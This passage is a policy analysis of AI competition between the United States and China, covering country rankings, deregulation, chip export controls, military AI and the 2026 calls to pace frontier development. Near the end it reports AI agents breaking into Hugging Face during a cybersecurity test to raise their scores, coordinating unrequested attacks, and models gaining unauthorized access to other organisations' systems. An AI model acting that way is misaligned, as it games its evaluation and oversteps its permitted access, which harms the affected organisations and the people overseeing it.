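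Some scores also go up when a government is careful. Oxford Insights gives higher scores to governments that protect rights and prepare for AI's risks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has an index of 28 indicators that measures how well its members follow its recommendation on AI. A government could improve its position in either index while deliberately slowing its developers down, so a rise in the rankings is not necessarily a sign of racing.

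### Rewarding what is easy to count

Stanford's experts considered education and responsible AI important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. They also gave the policy pillar a modest weight, partly because they lacked figures on government AI budgets. This is a sensible way to handle poor data, but the weights therefore reflect data availability as well as importance. The 2024 index omits public spending, one of the better signs of commitment.

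Several of Stanford's indicators come from the networking site LinkedIn, which is more popular in some countries than in others. The tool also measures responsible AI by counting papers submitted to six academic conferences, so a government that ran a strict testing programme but published nothing would get no credit for it on that measure.

Surveys of governments can collect information that is not public, but only if the governments answer. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 scores for the United States or Germany because neither took part. Its measure of AI in government therefore leaves out the United States, which comes first in all three of the main rankings.

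### Whether high scores predict anything

No published test appears to show whether countries with high scores go on to spend more on AI or get better results. Researchers could run such a test without much difficulty by taking the government strategy scores from 2020 and checking whether they predicted each government's AI spending over the next five years better than GDP and past spending alone. WITSA's finding does not test this, because it compares investment with a total that includes investment.

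The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money in CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects, yet Oxford Insights gives them 73 and 70 for policy capacity, lower than about 50 other countries, including Nigeria and Iran. This rough comparison proves little by itself, since the money includes plans as well as spending and covers much the same years as the scores. But a good measure of commitment should probably rank the two countries with the most disclosed money higher.

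### Comparing countries over time

The strongest argument for rankings is that they collect comparable figures for many countries every year. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* has yearly results going back to 2017, and anyone can download the data and change the weights. A reader who thinks Stanford gives too much weight to investment can reduce it and see how the ranking changes. This helps with disputes about weights but cannot supply missing indicators. If every pillar except policy is set to zero, the only remaining indicators are strategies, laws and mentions of AI in parliament.

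Comparisons over time are safest within a single edition. In its 2024 paper, Stanford ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reports that the next release ranked Britain sixth and India seventh for the same year. India's much-praised jump from seventh to third was a rise of one place when measured from the rank Stanford originally published.

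Other indexes have changed even more. The Global AI Index grew from 62 countries in 2023 to 83 in 2024 and added new indicators, according to SecurityInformed (2024). It later grew to 93 countries. Oxford Insights used to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition of its index had 40 indicators and three equally weighted pillars, according to *Data Critique*, from a project at the University of California, Los Angeles. The following edition used a new method, which may explain China's rise from 23rd to eighth as much as anything China did.

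Publishers of rankings also make mistakes. In December 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that Oxford Insights had ranked China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th. Oxford Insights then found errors and issued a corrected edition in January, which moved China to eighth, South Korea to fifth and the Philippines to 43rd.

Stanford HAI warns that ranks below the top few should be read flexibly, because small changes in weights can reorder them. Only 1.7 points separate fourth place from tenth in its latest list. Stanford plans to add three- or five-year averages so that one unusual year doesn't move a country several places. The American lead over China would remain under most changes in weights, but it is a lead in AI activity. The data are from 2024 and nearly two years old, and Stanford plans to update the tool by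 the end of 2026.

Some publishers avoid a total score. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) shows 17 indicators side by side. The European Union is at 109% of the American level in people's use of generative AI and 79% in research papers, but 16% in AI patents and 5% in both AI chips per person and private investment. Europeans use AI about as much as Americans do but have far fewer of the chips needed to build it. A simple average of the five figures, 43%, would hide this difference and suggest a moderate European lag in everything.

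## How competition shapes law, export controls and military policy

Rankings credit governments for AI laws and strategies regardless of why they adopted them. But politicians who want to cut regulation or sell chips can cite rivalry with China even when it isn't their reason. A policy is good evidence of racing only if rivalry caused it, so outsiders can learn much less from one that officials wanted anyway and used rivalry to justify.

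Four facts help show whether rivalry drove a decision: what the government decided, what reason it gave, who else wanted the decision, and what the state gave up. If a government bans exports of a chip over its own chipmaker's objections and loses tax revenue as a result, the ban is hard to explain without a rival. But if the same government scraps safety rules that its companies have disliked for years, it might have done so even without competition from China.

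The test can't always give a clear answer, since most decisions have several causes. Talk of China may win over the last few legislators a bill needs, even if most of its supporters have other motives. Rivalry then helps the bill pass without being the main reason for the policy.

### Deregulation in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety test results. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to Arbel and Tokson, he told officials a few days later to change policies that might inhibit AI development. His administration has since defended light regulation as a way to beat China. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

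Party politics explains the timing better than rivalry does. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and it was one of 78 Biden-era actions that Trump cancelled that day. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so the alarm it caused in Washington cannot have prompted the decision.

The government gave up information about its own companies' most powerful models when it rescinded the order, though a racing state would have reason to want that information. The order would have become less useful anyway, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below its threshold. Trump has also partly reversed course. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions an order he signed around the start of June to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. China was no less of a rival by then, so a simple account of racing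 does not explain the change.

Republicans have also tried repeatedly to *preempt* state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Two senators who had stressed the race still voted to remove it. Ted Cruz had said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and had backed the ban until it was clearly going to fail. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere.

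Republican lawmakers tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a narrower draft bill that would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Obernolte said the bill would help ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI".

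Companies that sell across the country would prefer one set of rules even if they had no foreign competitors, so the demand for preemption is weak evidence of racing. The federal government would also give up little, because the states would lose the power. And the draft bill includes duties that a government interested only in speed would leave out. AI developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety rules.

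Preemption remains contentious. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The bill Anthropic circulated

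In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

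Obernolte and Trahan had used the same numbers in June to define the risks that companies must plan for, but their draft refers to a "foreseeable and material risk". The difference between "material" and "imminent" could matter a lot in a law about blocking models. If testers find a 10% chance that a model will help someone cause such a disaster within three years, the risk is clearly material, but a judge might well decide that it is not imminent.

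*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wants, such as ideas about pacing AI development, because they were still too new. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply, which Mowshowitz finds inadequate. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite part of the draft.

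A company's proposal is not government policy, so it isn't evidence of how committed the United States is to racing. But companies have their own reasons to want limits on what regulators can do. If Congress passed a weak law after this kind of lobbying, a foreign observer could easily mistake the law for a decision to race.

### Why the European Union delayed its rules

The European Union has postponed the duties in its AI Act for *high-risk* systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, lending and medical devices. According to The National Law Review, one group of duties will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the other from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The protections will therefore start 16 months late in the first case and 12 months late in the second.

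The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration had been criticizing European digital rules for months.

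The delay would do little to help Europe build frontier models, because the EU did not postpone the separate duties for makers of large general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, so it fits a competition to adopt AI better than a race to AGI. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. Late standards and business pressure would probably have led to some delay even without American or Chinese competition, though fear of falling behind made it easier to defend.

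### American chip controls

Rivalry is a much better explanation for the American controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives mainly military reasons, including weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, but also cites human rights abuses. A bureau official also cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, the deadline in the State Council's 2017 plan. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) notes that the bureau linked the rules to a new policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

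American chipmakers opposed the export controls because they lost sales. When the government restricted another chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The company bore most of that loss, but the government also gave up tax revenue and risked retaliation. Few domestic businesses stood to gain, so the restriction was a fairly costly signal that the government wanted to stay ahead.

Since then, American policy has changed direction several times.

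| Date | Decision | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese military use and human rights abuses |
| **April 2025** | require licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China | the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| **July 2025** | allow H20 sales | Chinese companies already had an equivalent |
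| **January 2026** | consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | the security benefits of American leadership in AI |
| **November 2026** | restrict chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chinese companies were getting round existing rules |

In 2022 officials restricted chip sales to preserve American leadership in AI, and in 2026 they gave the same reason for allowing sales of better chips. That reason alone therefore cannot explain either policy.

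### Why selling chips does not fit a simple race

A state that is racing in the strict sense tries to slow its rival. Selling advanced chips to China does the opposite, because chips are the part of AI that China finds hardest to supply for itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire writes that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China. He estimates that three million H200s in a year would at least triple the AI computing power that China could add at home.

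A state that cared only about arriving first would refuse the sale at almost any price. Suppose Nvidia sells China a million H200s at $30,000 each and the government collects 25% of the revenue, or $7.5 billion. If a month's lead is worth $5 billion, as in the earlier illustration of short leads, the government comes out ahead only if the sale shortens the American lead by less than a month and a half.

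Officials who favour the sales see a different race, to set the world's standards, and a government might give up some of its lead in building models to win it. Fortune (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared a "digital Belt and Road", in which Huawei would supply other countries' AI infrastructure just as China has built roads and ports for them. On this view, every American chip sold in China denies Huawei a customer and some of the money it needs to catch up.

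The plan works only if China agrees to remain dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group, a research firm, doubts it will, because ending that dependence is a central aim of Chinese policy. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations discussion, expects Beijing to buy American chips now and use them to build its own industry.

Supporters also argue that the sales make little difference. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the decision who said that Huawei already had AI systems with comparable performance. McGuire thought Huawei had no plans to produce a chip as good as the H200 for at least two years. They could both be right, since Huawei can match a system by connecting more chips that are individually weaker. But Huawei can't make very many chips, so it could match one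 system and still fall short of the total American supply.

The administration was willing to help China build AI faster, but it set terms for the sales that protect part of the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. Exporters must also show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. Nvidia's best chips remained off limits.

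### Bargaining, lobbying or elections?

The clearest evidence for another motive concerns trade. In July 2025 Bessent described the H20 restriction as "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers needed. In June, however, Bessent had told Congress that the agreement was not a "quid pro quo". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, also described the H20 decision as part of the trade negotiation.

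In April, officials told Nvidia that the restriction on the chip would last "for the indefinite future" because the chip could go into a Chinese supercomputer. In July, they said China already had an equivalent. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) argued that the administration had misled the public about its intentions in either April or July.

In a larger bargain that autumn, China halted its most sweeping controls on critical minerals, and Trump paused a rule that had extended American restrictions to more Chinese companies, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the pause to end on November 9, 2026, unless the government extended it.

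If Washington will trade away part of its technical lead for minerals, that contradicts the idea that governments put AI leadership above everything else. Washington may still value the lead highly, since the minerals are essential for cars, electronics and weapons, and a government that was racing hard might accept the same bargain to keep its factories open. Such a trade also weakens future controls. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, asked why allies should restrict their own exports if the United States was prepared to trade its restrictions away.

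Lobbying is the other strong explanation. Rhodium Group says Nvidia went from the chief target of American technology controls to their "chief influencer". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump days before the company announced in July 2025 that H20 sales would resume. Huang also lobbied for months before the decision on the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

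Events in November 2026 were a rough test of that influence. Huang resigned on November 12 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Four days later the administration published a rule to close off China's access to AI chips through foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) quotes Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, as saying the revelations had put Nvidia's case for selling to China "into question".

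The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies' data centres there. It also covers rented computing. Previously, a Chinese company could train a model without importing chips by renting them in Malaysia over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters in May that they needed licences to sell such chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but those companies could still rent chips that others owned. Data centres that provide these companies with large amounts of computing now have 90 days to obtain licences.

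*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's term for the chips, "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". Companies use the same chips for ordinary AI, and officials can easily change a label, so the term does not prove that there is a race to superintelligence.

It is impossible to tell how much Nvidia's loss of influence contributed to the new rule, because other things changed that month too. The pause agreed in 2025 was due to expire, and Trump was on his way to meet Xi Jinping, having threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. Congress was also pressing for tighter rules. The House had passed a bill on remote access to chips, and senators had proposed several others, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

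The administration was also divided. The Commerce Department, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to act against Megaspeed. Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. The policy depended partly on which department was in charge, whereas the formal models treat a country as one player with fixed preferences.

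Elections may affect domestic AI regulation more than chip policy. The November chip rule came 13 days after the midterms, too late to win votes, and members of both parties had opposed the sales. On domestic regulation, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that a Congress controlled by Democrats from January could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, although AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

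Through all these reversals, Washington kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips, even though this cost the company sales. Rivalry is the most plausible reason. Bargaining and lobbying, rather than rivalry, explain why the limit for weaker chips rose from the H20 to the much stronger H200 in five months.

### China's restrictions on both imports and exports

China's handling of American chips looks even less like simple racing. After Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, China kept most of the chips out. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that a "very small quantity" had arrived. In August, China began admitting the chips case by case but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under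 case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would have more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger and about half that of Colossus 2. But Nvidia's accounts show only $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the quarter to late October. That would pay for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, so Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales yet. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China without explaining why.

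Even if the true number was far below 600,000, Beijing turned away computing power that Chinese AI companies badly wanted, in order to make the country less dependent on American technology. This is one of the most informative signals either government has sent, because it put China's own developers at a large disadvantage. The decision indicates a strong commitment to making chips at home, but not to reaching AGI as soon as possible. China may still expect to build AI faster in the long run if its chip industry can grow without competition from Nvidia.

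Together, the Chinese and American rules also made things harder for Chinese companies. Beijing pushed them to keep their H200s abroad, and three months later Washington tightened its rules on the foreign data centres they rely on.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would give open-source exports simpler licences. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

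The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China would give up little under this draft, since its companies could still sell access to their models and release them openly. A government determined to stop its rival from learning would first restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and study.

The controls could be more useful in negotiations. In August 2020, when Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included them. China's control of rare earths later helped it win concessions on chips. A list of restricted AI technologies would give it more leverage, and a way to keep Chinese start-ups from moving abroad. So the draft is better evidence that China has learned the value of export controls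 than that it is racing harder.

### Military orders and the risk of moving slowly

Competition is likely to shape military policy more than any other kind, because armed forces prepare to fight rivals. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him saying that "speed wins" in military AI, and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* here means how well an AI system does what people want it to do. Hegseth openly accepts a safety risk in return for speed, while most officials avoid the subject.

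Whether he is right depends on the system. Suppose that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%, and that each month of delay loses 1 unit of military value. If a failure would do 100 units of damage, as it might with software for ordering spare parts, the testing prevents 1 unit of damage on average but the delay loses 3, so the armed forces should deploy at once. If a failure would do 1,000 units of damage, as it might with a system that picks targets, the testing prevents 10 units on average, so they should test first. A general rule that slowness is the greater risk will be wrong for some of the systems where mistakes do the most harm.

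The Pentagon would have reasons to buy some AI even without rivalry with China. It has an enormous amount of paperwork, and technology companies want its contracts. Rivalry better explains the willingness to accept less reliable weapons, since armed forces normally want weapons that work. War can push states further toward accepting such weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that both Russia and Ukraine have used drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission.

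China had similar reasons before Hegseth took office. In its 2019 defence white paper, Beijing said warfare was moving towards greater use of AI, accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, and admitted that its own forces still lagged far behind the best. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are more striking given that demand, unless it expected the military to get its chips another way.

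Each side can therefore point to real activity by the other. But China has published nothing as frank as Hegseth's remark about alignment, so outsiders cannot tell whether its commanders would accept the same risks. A one-party state may be more reluctant than a democracy to trust weapons that might disobey. The two governments have agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They could probably agree on this because neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

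### What governments could do instead

Analysts have offered governments several alternatives to an all-out race. Of these, the Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, departs furthest from current policy. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out an attack and still respond doesn't have to strike first in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to put itself in a similar position on AGI, so that it would be safe even if a rival developed it first.

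They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as these emerge. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

This could make restraint more attractive by making countries less afraid of coming second. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, a country gained 1.2 by racing against a cautious rival. The gain exceeded the cost, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma. If better defences raised the value of second place from 4 to 6, the gain would fall to 0.8, and each country would prefer caution if its rival was cautious too. It would still need to be 80% confident that its rival would be cautious, so the strategy would help diplomacy but not replace it.

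Rideout has two obvious weaknesses. A rival may find it hard to tell a programme for countering AI weapons from one for building them, which is an example of the security dilemma. The strategy also does not restrict the pace of development, so it protects less against loss of control than against a hostile state. An AI system that escaped its makers' control could do great damage even to a country with excellent defences against China.

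The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, offers a more conventional programme in *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). The commission behind it worked from October 2025 to June 2026 and covered innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and allies. The report argues that adoption deserves the same priority as frontier models, and that America cannot compete effectively unless its citizens trust AI. Its proposals include more federal research money, immigration reform, a system for reporting AI incidents and "calibrated" export controls.

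The commission would broaden the competition rather than end it. It considers it urgent that America lead in the most capable models, partly because of recent models' cybersecurity abilities. Of its 19 commissioners, 13 work for technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Obernolte was an honorary co-chair. People in these positions know a lot about AI, but they were unlikely to recommend that America build less of it. Still, a government that took the commission's advice about trust seriously would have a competitive reason to regulate, and would find it harder to argue that every safety rule helps China.

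The commission also proposes a national scorecard to track American competitiveness in all six areas. Like the international rankings, it would mostly measure capability. If it also recorded what the government gave up for each policy, and who had asked for it, the public could better judge which of those sacrifices the competition with China required.

Arbel and Tokson want the United States to change its goal and lead by making AI that is more useful, reliable and safe. They want it to judge each regulation by its costs and benefits, as it does for medicines or cars. They also favour a measured pace at the frontier and international agreements on military AI. Their proposal depends on their view that leads in AI are brief. Officials who expect AI to improve itself rapidly will not accept that view, but they could adopt much of the Rideout strategy without changing their minds about what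 AGI will do.

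## The 2026 calls to slow down, and how governments answered

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more demanding proposal than any of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and on governments to help them do it. Because the call came from someone who builds frontier models and followed a real accident, governments' answers are a fair test of the claim that they will not stop. A refusal supports the claim only if the government took the danger seriously and still feared its rival more.

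### What Amodei asked for

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to raise their scores. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the accident led OpenAI to pause training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace itself. Employees of OpenAI and other labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the labs' first temporary slowdowns were welcome but that "predictable, verifiable pacing" was still missing.

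Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. And the agents in the July incident had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could hijack computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In his view a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous system might misbehave. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

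His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside testers would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
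- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

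### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei attached a condition to his proposal. As Bauschard (2026) summarizes it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The rule allows only a short slowdown. Epoch AI puts the average American lead since 2023 at seven months. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, American labs could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before Chinese labs caught up. Either way, they would gain seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The gap might close more slowly, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from.

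To gain more time, the United States would need a Chinese slowdown or a larger lead, and Amodei wanted both. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. If such controls extended the lead to 18 months, American companies could slow down by a year and still be six months ahead. But the controls would hold China back even if American companies never slowed down.

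Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Like other critics, he doubts that a brief lead in models brings military dominance and fears that a rival about to fall far behind might attack first.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable in one part of the essay and as an obedient weapon in another. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk misaligned AI and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided it. Amodei's argument is weaker in its belief that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks. The July accident happened at an American company, and *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting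 global governance* (Chen, 2026) mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to like the plan. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to everyone protects whoever is ahead, and tighter chip controls would hurt Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic also has long-term political aims, since it argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI. These interests made the proposal easy for opponents to dismiss, though they don't make the danger less real, and embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic too.

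### The American answers

Trump dismissed the proposal within days. According to Garekar, he made a live phone call to a Los Angeles conference where Jensen Huang was speaking, called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. Trump also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not impose a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both remarks. Hsiao reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option. Johnson and these governments were rejecting something Amodei had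 not proposed.

| | On the danger of AI | On China | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | catastrophic damage possible within a year | a Chinese lead would be a grave danger | slow down, but keep the lead |
| **Trump** | "a hoax" | the United States must stay in front | keep going |
| **Johnson** | AI needs guardrails so that it does not run out of control | losing the edge would threaten national security | no moratorium |
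| **Bessent** | labs should be accountable | a Chinese lead would be a grave danger | stay ahead |

Johnson's answer fits the claim best, because he accepts that AI could get out of control and still puts the competition first. Trump's fits less well because he thinks the shared danger is imaginary. That gives him little reason to slow down, whatever China does, so his refusal is weak evidence of how he would weigh a danger he believed in. A worse accident might change Trump's mind, but it might not change Johnson's unless he also had reason to expect China to slow down.

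Trump's administration has already held back frontier models once, banning Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. The ban did not stop Anthropic from developing new models, and two weeks is a small part of a seven-month lead. Still, officials were willing to restrain the leading American company over a specific risk.

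The people who encouraged Trump to refuse had interests of their own. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, sells chips, and a slower industry might buy fewer of them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is a technology investor. He accused Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and said the labs also feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump sees AI as a driver of the economy, and he was speaking less than eight weeks before the midterm elections.

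Sacks also told the labs they could slow down without anyone's permission. A company acting alone can, but American antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

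The suit may fail, since companies can publicly support the same policy without making a deal. But it gives them a reason to avoid the second step of Amodei's plan until the government helps. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, including some that might want the guidance.

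### The Chinese answers

Chinese officials objected mainly to the terms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to develop AI jointly. He neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out. Stan reports that the commerce ministry responded more harshly, describing the essay in the state-run newspaper Global Times as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

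Chinese experts told the same newspaper that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Xiang Ligang, another industry observer, complained that Amodei was asking for restrictions to hold China back while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation.

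A state newspaper has reason to publish this view, since China would benefit from looser chip controls. The experts also ignore a disagreement between the two American camps. In September the administration still allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the kind of sale Amodei wanted to stop.

But the experts are right about the terms. Under Amodei's rule, the United States would never slow down enough for China to catch up, so a Chinese government that joined would be agreeing to stay behind. Japan eventually abandoned the naval treaties over similar terms. China might still gain from such an agreement if it thought losing control of AI was likely enough. Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued to Chen that fear of China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy. Nobody has offered China a limit that would apply equally to both countries, though its leaders might accept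 one if they share Xin's concern.

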